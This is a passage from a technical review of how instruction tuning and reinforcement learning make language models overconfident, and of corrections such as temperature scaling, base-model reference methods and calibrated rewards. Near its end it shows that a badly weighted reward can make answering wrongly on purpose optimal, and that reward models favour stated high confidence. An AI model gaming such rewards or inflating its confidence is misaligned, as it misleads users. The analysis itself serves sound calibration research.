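| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

The paper emphasizes that near-certain errors increased almost 14-fold, from 63 to 852. That figure overstates the problem, because near-certain correct answers also became nearly four times as common. The last column is a fairer comparison, and it still gets worse at every stage. The values in that column are harder to interpret than their trend. For a three-token answer, a geometric mean token probability of 0.95 means the exact string has a probability of only 0.86, so a calibrated model could be wrong in up to 14% of such cases.

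Answers stayed at about three tokens throughout the Tülu 3 series, so length can't explain the trend. Length does distort the Mistral results, though. The supervised version answered in sentences of about 11 tokens, and few of these answers reached a mean probability of 0.95. It therefore made only 13 near-certain errors, against 186 for the base model, but this drop alone doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning cured overconfidence.

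For five other pairs of models, Huang and colleagues report an ECE of 0.02 to 0.10 in the base models and 0.26 to 0.40 in the tuned ones. These figures need caution because the paper's results conflict. It gives the base Llama 3.1 model an overall accuracy of 55%, but accuracies of 32% and 49% on the two sets of questions that make up the total, which can't average 55%. Tuning also lowers accuracy in the overall results but raises it in the breakdown. Both sets of results show calibration getting worse, as do other studies, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

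No training stage consistently reduces the branching factor the most, either. Yang and colleagues measured it on story writing in two sizes of OLMo 2, whose developers released the intermediate versions. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 42% and DPO by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO reduced it more, by 26% compared with 15%. In a third series, from other developers, supervised fine-tuning lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or the usual RLHF algorithm then lowered it to 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected preferences on the model's newest answers lowered it less in this second step.

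Even a single training stage can affect calibration in different ways. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 ways of scoring confidence on six models and three datasets, before and after supervised fine-tuning. The quality of the scores could change considerably after one pass through the data, and the best score depended on the number of passes. A calibration result may therefore no longer hold after a little more training.

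*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) followed one model during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with eight samples per problem. Accuracy improved, but average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, including on wrong answers, and calibration got worse. The variance of the confidence scores also fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, which left less room to tell answers apart by their confidence.

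These results suggest that more than one stage of training can harm calibration. Supervised fine-tuning seems to do the most harm when developers train repeatedly on a small, uniform dataset, and can do little harm otherwise. Preference training and reinforcement learning usually make models more overconfident, and the main contrary result comes from an experiment that limited how far RLHF could change the model.

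### What outsiders can test on current models

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that tuning will keep damaging calibration until developers measure it routinely. Its evidence of this damage comes from the GPT-4 report and from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. The open models compared above date from 2025 or earlier, and no published test compares the leading models of late 2026 before and after tuning.

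Applied studies show that extreme confidence is still common in tuned models people use. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) asked three of them whether medical reports contained an error, and read the probabilities of "true" and "false". At least 80% of each model's probabilities fell in the bins nearest 0% and 100%. ECE was 0.09 for Qwen3 (32B), 0.14 for Llama 3.3 (70B) and 0.19 for Gemma 3 (27B). Most of the small specialized classifiers also gave extreme probabilities, but their ECE was only about 0.03, because extreme probabilities don't hurt calibration when the answers are right often enough. The study has no results for the three base models, so we can't tell how much of the error came from tuning.

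For most closed models, outsiders can't run even this test. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), OpenAI has withdrawn token probabilities from its reasoning models, Google has disabled them for Gemini 3 models, and Anthropic never offered them. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that in several families, earlier flagship models provided token probabilities but the newest release doesn't. Users can still measure a finished model's calibration by sampling its answers, but to measure what tuning changed, they would also need the base model, which the companies seldom release.

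## Why instruction tuning sharpens the distribution, and how to correct it

Log loss is lowest when a model reports the true probability, but a reward for correct answers doesn't have this property. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and everything the model has learned supports A with a probability of 70%. If the model answers A with probability q and earns one point for a correct answer, its expected reward is

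0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The reward rises in a straight line with q, so it is highest when q is 100%. Suppose A is correct 70% of the time and B 30%. A model that gives the two answers in those proportions is right in 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of its attempts, while a model that always answers A is right in 70%. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model towards certainty about A, even though A is still correct only 70% of the time.

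Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. It could happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because the model with the highest expected reward would give all its probability to the best output.

### The penalty for leaving the base model

Developers usually limit the collapse by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, which is the base model or a version with supervised fine-tuning. The training program then maximises

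expected reward − β × KL(new model, base model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of ln(new probability / base probability) over answers drawn from the new model. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The number β sets how strong the penalty is for moving away from the base model.

Let p(x) be the base model's probability for answer x, q(x) the new model's, and r(x) the expected reward. The quantity to maximise is

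sum over x of q(x) × [r(x) − β ln(q(x) / p(x))]

To find the optimum, define another distribution,

q\*(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing p(x) in terms of q\*(x) turns the quantity into

β ln Z − β × KL(q, q\*)

The first part doesn't depend on q, and the second is never positive, so the maximum is at q = q\*. There, each answer's base probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

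In the example, the expected reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. If β is 0.2, the odds of A over B are multiplied by exp(0.4/0.2), or about 7.4. They rise from 2.3 to 17.2, so the model ends up assigning A a probability of 94.5%, although A is still right 70% of the time. This assumes that the model can't learn in training which of these questions have B as the answer. If it could, its accuracy would rise too, and some of the added confidence would be justified.

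Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This interpretation justifies the final probabilities only if the reward adds information that the base model lacks. Here the expected reward of 0.7 repeats information already in the base model, so the formula counts that information twice.

DPO starts from the same objective, with a reward inferred from preferences, so the formula also describes its optimum. In practice, training may stop before reaching that optimum, and the network may be unable to represent it exactly.

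### Undoing the sharpening with one temperature

With two answers, the temperature that restores a starting probability p is

T = 1 + (2p − 1) / (β × ln(p / (1 − p)))

With β at 0.2, this gives:

| Starting probability, also the accuracy | After tuning | Temperature that undoes it | After correction with 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80.3% | 3.5 | 60.2% |
| 70% | 94.5% | 3.4 | 69.8% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 2.8 | 86.1% |

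A temperature of 3.4 is close to right for every row, though no single temperature is exactly right for all of them. If the three rows are equally common, it reduces the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 18.2 percentage points to 1.4. Most of the remaining error is in the most confident answers. A starting probability of 99% would end up at 94% after the correction.

Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the miscalibration of Anthropic's RLHF models on three sets of questions. The fact that one temperature worked on all three supports the formula, because we would expect this if training had sharpened the whole distribution fairly evenly. The value of 2.5 can't confirm the formula, because the β of 0.2 above is invented. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no temperature can repair.

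The standard way to choose the temperature, called temperature scaling, is to try different values on held-out questions with known answers and keep the one with the lowest log loss. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this lowered the ECE of three tuned models on MMLU from between 0.11 and 0.24 to between 0.02 and 0.05.

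Rewarding correctness also changes the probabilities of the other answers. Suppose a base model gives answers A, B and C calibrated probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Rewarding correctness with β at 0.2 changes them to 88.9%, 9.9% and 1.2%. The 80% region shrinks from A and B, which include the right answer 90% of the time, to A alone, which is right 60% of the time. A temperature of about 2.8 brings A back to 60%, B to 27% and C to 13%, so the 80% region again contains A and B.

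Adjusting the temperature works because a reward for correctness keeps the answers in their original order. A reward for a pleasing style might move C above B, and no change in temperature would undo that. Conformal prediction can still restore average coverage, but its regions will be larger than necessary.

A temperature fitted on one kind of question may also fail on another. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Temperatures fitted on similar questions reduced the ECE to between 0.02 and 0.06. Temperatures fitted on Alpaca's general instructions helped two models but harmed the other two, raising the ECE of Tülu 3 from 0.178 to 0.251 and that of Vicuna from 0.058 to 0.095.

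### A separate temperature for each token

*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why a single temperature can fail. Tokens that carry an answer or a fact are a small part of ordinary text, so they have little influence on a temperature fitted to whole responses. Tuned models are also more overconfident about some kinds of token than others.

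Their method adds a layer that reads the model's internal state and calculates one temperature for all the scores at each position, so the ranking of the tokens stays the same. The researchers trained the layer on general instructions with answers written by GPT-4. They used ordinary log loss where the model's top token was correct. Where it was wrong, the training target was an equal probability for every token in the vocabulary, so increasing confidence in a mistake could never reduce the loss.

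For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the ECE changed as follows:

| Test | No correction | One temperature | One per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |

The training instructions were unrelated to these tests, so the method transferred better than a single temperature. The benefit varied, however. For a Qwen model on TriviaQA, the ECE fell only from 0.272 to 0.254. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the same questions, a single temperature did almost as well on ECE and had a better Brier score (0.185 against 0.200). On the two tests with free-form answers, the confidence was only an average of token probabilities.

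The method partly restores the top answer's probability, but its training target is wrong for the distribution as a whole. Suppose the model's first choice is right 70% of the time and its second choice is right the other 30%. The loss is lowest when the model spreads that 30% evenly over the vocabulary instead of giving it to the second choice. The target therefore doesn't ensure that high-probability regions are accurate, and Xie and colleagues don't report their coverage.

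### Preference collapse

Rewards based on human preferences sharpen the distribution in a similar way. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, but the tuned model favors apples by 90% to 10%. In the extreme case, which the paper calls preference collapse, the minority's choice almost disappears.

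The usual reward model assumes that people choose the first of two responses with probability

exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2))

A preference of 70% therefore means that the rewards differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If the base model also favours apples by 70% to 30%, the optimum raises those odds (2.3 to 1) to the power 1 + 1/β. The probability of apples becomes 90% when β is about 0.63 and 99.4% when β is 0.2. Better preference data wouldn't help, because the reward model in this calculation is already perfect. A temperature of 1 + 1/β would undo the sharpening exactly, but only because the base model and the people started with the same 70% to 30% split.

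Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for entropy. The derivation is the same as before, but with no base model and β equal to 1, so the optimum is proportional to exp(reward), which gives exactly the 70/30 split. The practical version applies only to responses that resemble natural language. In experiments, it reduced the KL divergence between the tuned model and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 (7B), and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT model.

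This remedy is meant to match the model's whole distribution to people's preferences, but an answer that 70% of people prefer isn't necessarily right 70% of the time.

### Fine-tuning on questions with known answers

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) extend this explanation to multiple-choice exam questions. They argue that a model trained to favour one of two responses also comes to favour one of the letters A, B, C and D, whether or not it is correct. This is plausible, but rewarding correct answers would also produce overconfidence, and their experiments don't separate the two causes.

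Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the finished model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with log loss on the correct letter. They tested it on 2,000 other questions from the same sources. Besides the ordinary ECE for the top answer, they measured class-wise ECE, which covers all four options:

| Model | Top-answer ECE: tuned | One temperature | Fine-tuned | Class-wise ECE: tuned | One temperature | Fine-tuned |
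|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (8B) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.095 | 0.034 | 0.058 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.098 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.087 | 0.036 | 0.080 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.091 | 0.040 | 0.071 |

Fine-tuning gave the best probabilities for the top answer and raised accuracy by one to four points. But a single temperature did better on all four models when the score covered every option. High-probability regions also depend on the probabilities of all the options, so a single temperature might give better coverage too, but the researchers didn't measure coverage.

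Xiao and colleagues also describe a limit on combining accuracy with calibration, which is the accuracy of the most accurate model that is still perfectly calibrated. A less accurate model can in principle become calibrated without losing accuracy, but a more accurate one must have some calibration error. When they trained Tülu 3 on the text of the questions as well as the answers, it reached 83% accuracy, but its ECE was 0.090 even with an added penalty for miscalibration.

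The threshold can't be a general law about top-answer calibration, because a model of any accuracy can get an ECE of zero by always reporting its overall accuracy. It must therefore come from what a particular network learns under a particular training method. The researchers leave open where the threshold lies.

The same remedy did much worse in a later test. Jin and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, applied it to the same four models and found an ECE of about 0.24 on questions similar to the training data. When they trained on Alpaca instead, the ECE was between 0.17 and 0.20, which was worse than no treatment for Vicuna and OLMo 2. The runs on similar questions raised accuracy more than the earlier runs did, from 45% to 56% for Vicuna, so heavier training may explain the difference.

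Their alternative, CALM, trains with log loss while adjusting a separate temperature and offset for each vocabulary token to increase entropy on held-out questions. With Alpaca as the training data, top-answer ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.105 for Tülu 3 and from 0.335 to 0.082 for Mistral, though Mistral also lost eight points of accuracy. On open-ended trivia, with answers grouped by meaning, the average error over the four models fell from 0.085 to 0.067. The entropy step needs no correct answers, but entropy doesn't measure whether confidence has fallen far enough. The researchers selected their settings by the lowest ECE, which does require correct answers. CALM improved the calibration of the top answer's probability in all four models, but class-wise ECE did not improve in OLMo 2.

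### The base model as a reference

Correct answers are expensive in fields such as medicine, where only experts can supply them. If the base model is well calibrated, its probabilities can be used instead to set the tuned model's temperature. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) runs the base and tuned models on questions without known answers and chooses the temperature that brings the tuned model's distribution closest to the base model's.

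Doing this on every question makes the tuned model underconfident. Suppose there are two options and the tuned model gives A 90%, while the base model gives it 40%. A temperature can lower A to 50% but no further, so the closest match is an infinite temperature. Such questions push the overall temperature too high. The base model's confidence also concerns its own answer, and the tuned model's different answer is often better. (With four options, a finite temperature can still be best, for example when the tuned model's close second choice is the base model's first. The paper's proof overlooks this.)

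Their method, DACA, therefore uses only questions on which the two models agree. It reduced the ECE of Gemma 3 (12B) on MMLU from 0.237 to 0.086, slightly lower than the 0.098 they got by fitting temperatures with correct answers. The reference can also be a different model's base version, and using Gemma's reduced the ECE of GPT-4o on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

However, two models are more likely to agree on easy questions, so a temperature fitted only to questions where they agree may be wrong for the others. A successor method, Dual-Align (also called DiCal), tries to use the questions where they disagree as well. Luo and colleagues compared the two models' predictions at each layer of the network. On questions where the models agree, the predictions stay similar throughout, and the tuned model differs mainly in its final confidence. Where they disagree, the predictions diverge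 sharply at an intermediate layer.

For each question, the method finds the layer where the difference grows most and measures how evenly support for the chosen answer is spread over the layers from there on. This spread tends to be abnormally uneven in overconfident tuned models. The method then chooses one temperature that brings both the evenness and the final probabilities closer to the base model's. It gives more weight to matching the evenness when the jump between layers is larger.

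| ECE on MMLU | Tuned model | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

In two of the three models, Dual-Align did almost as well as a temperature fitted with correct answers. It did less well on other sizes of Qwen2.5, with an ECE still above 0.09 at both 7 and 32 billion parameters. It is also not obvious why a measure of internal layers should reveal the right amount of confidence. The paper's proof only bounds the calibration error by the mismatch between the models plus a constant that depends on the base model.

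Both methods produce a single temperature, which can restore the top answer's probability and enlarge regions that are too small but can't correct the order of the other answers. Both also depend on the base model being calibrated on the questions being asked. On the marble problems of Lovering and colleagues, for example, matching the base model would copy its errors.

### Training a model to sample

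When a request has no single right answer, the whole distribution matters. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 instruction-tuned models on prompts that ask for one random number from a named distribution. One training method used the exact probability of each possible next token, and the other used ordinary log loss on many numbers drawn from the distribution.

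The researchers fine-tuned the models on 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 others. The distance between the models' samples and the correct distribution typically fell to between a quarter and a half of its previous value. Adjusting the temperature instead of fine-tuning gave better results only for the smallest model, even when the researchers chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results.

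The training also affected requests in ordinary language, such as naming a random city. For 102 such requests, the researchers measured the size of the first token's 90% region, which is the number of tokens needed to reach 90% of the probability. With the exact-probability version, the average size for Gemma 3 (27B) rose from 2.3 tokens to 63, and the share of distinct answers rose from 6% to 40%.

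A larger region isn't necessarily better, and no one knows the correct distribution for a random city. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the same training enlarged the region from 45 tokens to 711, but the share of distinct answers fell from 57% to 45%. Log loss on ordinary text stayed the same or improved in 11 of the 12 models, which suggests the training did more than flatten every distribution. But scores on school mathematics fell substantially. When the prompt specifies a target distribution, the method can bring the model's whole distribution closer to it. Baldelli and colleagues did not test whether the method makes confidence in factual answers more accurate.

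### Keeping the model purely statistical

In *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, Abram Demski proposes avoiding the distortion instead of repairing it. Demski regards base models as the best statistical models anyone has built, and objects to developers using them only as raw material for chatbots. If a user asks a chatbot for a news article from 2030, the result could be a real extrapolation, a science-fiction cliché or something written to please, and the user can't tell which.

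Under the proposal, developers would label training texts with their author, date, type and topic. A user could then request a text labelled "news article" and "2030", and the model would generate one from its distribution for texts with those labels. This is conditioning, which restricts a distribution without sharpening what remains. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a system that must never swear. Removing every text with a swear word and rescaling the rest leaves the relative probabilities of the remaining texts unchanged. If the only two acceptable replies had probabilities of 40% and 20%, they would now have 67% and 33%, and the first would still be twice as likely.

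Demski would also train the model to make its answers consistent with each other. For instance, the probability of a text given a date should follow by Bayes' rule from the probability of the date given the text:

p(text | date) = p(date | text) × p(text) / p(date)

Rewording a request should also leave the distribution unchanged. Consistency doesn't guarantee calibration, as Kadane pointed out about coherent forecasters. Demski mentions calibration only as a further property that training could target.

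For developers who keep the usual methods, Demski suggests sampling exercises like those Baldelli and colleagues tested, and questions the direction of the KL penalty. The usual penalty averages over the new model's answers, so it penalises new behaviour much more than the loss of old behaviour. In the 70/30 example, a model that never answers B has a divergence from the base model of only ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36. Averaging over the base model's answers would make the divergence infinite.

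A purely statistical model would be harder to use as an assistant. Demski suggests getting a chat persona by conditioning on a helpful author with good intentions. Demski also suggests using the model to filter its own outputs for dangerous content. Both ideas are untested, and Demski accepts that the usual approach has been successful. Labels for author and date don't separate true statements from popular myths, so the model could be calibrated to text and still be overconfident about facts.

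The proposal also gives up the ability gained by rewarding correct results. For short answers, a program can avoid part of this loss by always picking the most probable answer, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. This doesn't work for long solutions, where the most probable text may be useless. Reinforcement learning can make correct solutions more likely at every step, which is a large part of why developers accept worse calibration.

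## Probabilities and intervals that the model states

Most of the corrections described so far need token probabilities, which users of the leading commercial models usually can't see. But anyone can ask a model to state its confidence, which it generates like any other text.

Suppose a model answers "Charles Darwin" and then has to state its confidence as a percentage. It might give the token "95" a probability of 60%, "99" 30% and "70" 10%. The 60% is the probability that the model writes "95", not the probability that the answer is right. A base model that matched text perfectly would write each figure as often as people do in the same context, so its figures would reflect how much people know. Lin and colleagues note that GPT-3, an early base model, beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than people at arithmetic like 2 × 3 × 7. If it copied human confidence,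 its stated confidence would be too low for security questions and too high for arithmetic.

Stated confidence has some advantages. A single stated probability can cover every wording of a claim, or every right answer to a request like "Name a prime number". A model can also state a range as easily as a percentage.

### Training a model to state its confidence

In 2022, Lin and colleagues showed that GPT-3 could learn to state useful probabilities for its answers. They trained it on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and its percentage accuracy on problems of that type. An easy problem could therefore get a low percentage if most problems of its type were hard.

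They then tested the model on two other kinds of problem, some with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, and some involving multiplication and division. The calibration error below is similar to ECE, but each bin has the same number of answers.

| Source of the confidence | Several right answers: Brier score | Calibration error | Multiplication and division: Brier score | Calibration error |
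|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, after training | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "true", after training | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| The same figure for every answer | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

The stated percentages were clearly best on questions with several right answers. Token probabilities do badly on these questions because the model divides its probability among the right answers. On multiplication and division, however, the stated percentages had more than twice the calibration error of giving the same percentage for every question. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model stays moderately calibrated on new kinds of problem, which is fair for the questions with several right answers but generous for multiplication and division. They also suspect that the model could write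 only percentages it had seen in training.

### Asking tuned models directly

Instruction-tuned models can state a confidence without special training. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. For comparison, they sampled ten answers to each question and used the share with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. The questions came from TriviaQA, from science exams (SciQ) and from TruthfulQA. These are the average ECEs over the five models:

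| Source of the confidence | Trivia | Science exams | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples | 0.106 | 0.228 | 0.428 |
| Stated, with one guess | 0.057 | 0.220 | 0.382 |
| Stated, with four guesses | 0.062 | 0.085 | 0.256 |

According to the paper's abstract, stated confidence often halves the ECE. With one guess, the ECE halved only on trivia, and only for three of the five models. The other large gains came from asking the model for four guesses, each with its own probability, and using the one it rated most probable. This method is based on a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering didn't improve the calibration of its stated confidence.

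Part of the stated figures' advantage also disappears after temperature scaling. When Tian and colleagues applied it to both kinds of confidence, the sampled shares had a better Brier score than the one-guess stated figures on trivia for four of the five models. The stated figures still scored better on misconceptions for all five. A model that has learned a myth may repeat it in every sample, which counts as 100% confidence, while its stated figure can be lower.

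Tests from 2026 are less favourable to stated confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.435 for stated confidence and 0.311 for token probabilities, averaged over five sets of mathematical problems. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, tested two Qwen models after reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. The models' stated confidence had an ECE between 0.32 and 0.50, similar to or slightly worse than that of their answers' token probabilities.

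These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the tests were so different. Tian and colleagues compared stated probabilities with the shares of sampled answers, while the 2026 papers used token probabilities from a single reply. The 2026 papers tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models have, and included very hard mathematics problems.

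The difficulty of the questions probably matters most, because a model that habitually states high confidence is much more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones. On MATH-500, the easiest of the five sets, Qwen3-8B was right 83% of the time and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.115. On the 2025 AIME, it was right 18% of the time and the ECE was 0.665. If its stated confidence was too high at every level, it averaged about 94% on MATH-500 and 85% on the AIME, a drop of only about ten points while accuracy fell by 65. The 2023 models were also poorly calibrated on questions about misconceptions, where their one-guess ECE was between 0.35 and 0.44.

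### Stated intervals

For a question with a numerical answer, a user can ask the model for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value. This range is a high-probability region that the model states directly, and its coverage is easy to test.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tests the intervals that models state for Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that hardly anyone knows, such as the number of pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The study took 1,000 questions from an American school competition and used half for testing. The answers are whole powers of ten, so the model replies with two whole numbers, L and U, for a range from 10^L to 10^U. The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model.

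On average, the 99% intervals contained the true value only 65% of the time. Asking for a higher level made almost no difference, as the results for GPT-4o-mini show:

| Level requested | Coverage of stated intervals | Coverage of regions from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

For the last column, the researchers asked the model for the exponent alone and read the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. They collected exponents, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reached the confidence level, then used the range from the lowest to the highest. These ranges had much better coverage than the intervals the same model wrote. Some of the improvement may come from including every exponent between the lowest and highest, which can only enlarge the region.

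Errors in the answer key may account for some of the misses. The key says it would take 10^13 pennies to cover Pennsylvania. The state's area is about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny is 19 millimetres wide, so the correct number is roughly 3 × 10^14. An interval of 10^14 to 10^15 would therefore count as a miss even though it contains the correct number. But the interval score shows that errors of this size can't explain most of the problem.

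Coverage alone would reward a model for giving enormous ranges. The interval score, which Robert Winkler introduced in 1972, also penalises width. With α equal to 1 minus the level, it is

score = (U − L) + (2/α) × distance from the true value to the interval

and lower is better. The distance is zero if the interval contains the true value. At the 90% level, missing by one power of ten costs 20 points. At 99% it costs 200.

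This is a proper scoring rule for intervals. Suppose the model raises the lower end L by a small amount d. The width falls by d, but the penalty grows by (2/α) × d whenever the true value is below L. The expected change is

d × [(2/α) × P(true value below L) − 1]

which is zero when the probability of a value below L is α/2. The same argument applies to the upper end. The best 90% interval therefore leaves out 5% at each end, and a model can't improve its expected score by reporting a narrower or wider one.

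GPT-4o-mini's average score at the 99% level was 238. It missed 36% of the time, so its misses must have been off by about three powers of ten on average, although a few huge errors could account for most of that average.

Epstein and colleagues corrected the intervals with conformal prediction. For each training question, they measured how far the true value lay outside the stated interval, counting the distance as negative if the value lay inside. They then extended every interval at both ends by the amount needed to cover the true value in the required share of these questions. This brought coverage close to the requested level for all three models. At 99%, it lowered the average score from 293 to 119.

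A score of 119 is still poor. If 1% of the corrected intervals missed, either the intervals were dozens of powers of ten wide or the few misses were off by dozens of powers of ten. The correction also widens every interval by the same amount, including those for questions the model knows well.

### Do models see only part of their own uncertainty?

Coverage hardly changes with the level, and Epstein and colleagues suggest that this is because a model uses only part of its own distribution for each answer. In their account, this part is a slice at a random position that holds a share β of the probability, and the model gives its interval as if the slice were the whole distribution. A 90% interval then holds only 0.9 × β of the full distribution. If β is 0.65 and the full distribution is correct, coverage should be 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63%, 59% and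 64%.

If this is right, asking the same question many times would recover the full distribution. At the 90% level, with β at 0.65, the lower end of the interval is equally likely to fall anywhere between the 3.25% and 38.25% points of the full distribution. So 5% of these lower ends fall below the 5% point, which is where a correct interval should start. This result is the same for any β, so the method doesn't require knowing its value. The researchers proved this but didn't test it on a model.

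A simpler possible explanation for the flat coverage is that models write intervals of a customary width whatever level the user requests. The two explanations predict different results when a model answers the same question repeatedly. If the intervals are narrow only because that width is customary, they may stay in nearly the same place each time, and combining them would not help. A third possibility is that the model's full distribution is wrong, which repetition could not fix.

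### Reward models that prefer confident answers

Instruction tuning could teach a model to state high confidence if high confidence earns more reward. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether it does by having reward models grade two copies of the same answer, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher grade, even when the dataset marked the answer as the worse of a pair.

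The researchers then trained Llama 3 (8B) in several ways, starting from a version with supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary RLHF used no requests for confidence. Another run added such requests to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so the reward model's preference could affect the stated scores. These are the ECEs when the model answered without reasoning first:

| Training | Everyday knowledge | Common misconceptions | Professional exams |
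|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.208 | 0.461 | 0.431 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.173 | 0.425 | 0.408 |
| RLHF with requests for confidence | 0.222 | 0.548 | 0.495 |
| Same, with a corrected reward model | 0.121 | 0.399 | 0.385 |
| Same, with a corrected reward calculation | 0.046 | 0.349 | 0.332 |

Ordinary RLHF lowered this model's ECE in nine of twelve comparisons, partly because accuracy rose, although Leng and colleagues write that it worsened calibration. The run with requests for confidence is better evidence for their explanation. Its ECE was higher than ordinary RLHF's in nine of the twelve comparisons, as expected if the reward model's preference harms calibration only when its input includes confidence scores.

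One remedy trains the reward model further on answers with random confidence scores. It learns to prefer a high score on the better answer of each pair and a low score on the worse one. The other remedy leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated score from the answer, gets a reward r for what remains, and compares r with a running average:

new reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

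If the average is 1, an answer with a reward of 1.5 gets 1.9 when the model states 90% and 1.1 when it states 10%. An answer with a reward of 0.5 gets 0.1 when the model states 90% and 0.9 when it states 10%.

Neither remedy needs correct answers, since both rely on the reward model's judgement of quality. But the new reward isn't a proper scoring rule. It is linear in the stated confidence, so the expected reward is always highest at 0% or 100%, depending on whether the model expects to do better than average. The corrected calculation lowered the ECE on everyday knowledge to 0.046, but right answers had higher stated confidence than wrong ones only about 58% of the time (counting ties as half), the same as after ordinary RLHF. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering confidence in general.

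### Making honest confidence the best policy

A model rewarded for verifiably correct answers gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states, so a confident error gets the same reward as a hesitant one.

Damani and colleagues proposed subtracting the Brier score from this reward. With stated confidence c, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the formula for the expected Brier score gives

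expected reward = p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

The model does best by stating c = p, which earns p². Since p² increases with p, it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The second property depends on the weight of the Brier term. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show how a badly chosen reward can encourage wrong answers. Suppose a model always states its confidence honestly:

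| Chance of being right | Correctness and Brier | Brier alone | Correctness and double Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | −0.21 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| 0%, by answering wrongly on purpose | 0 | 0 | 0 |

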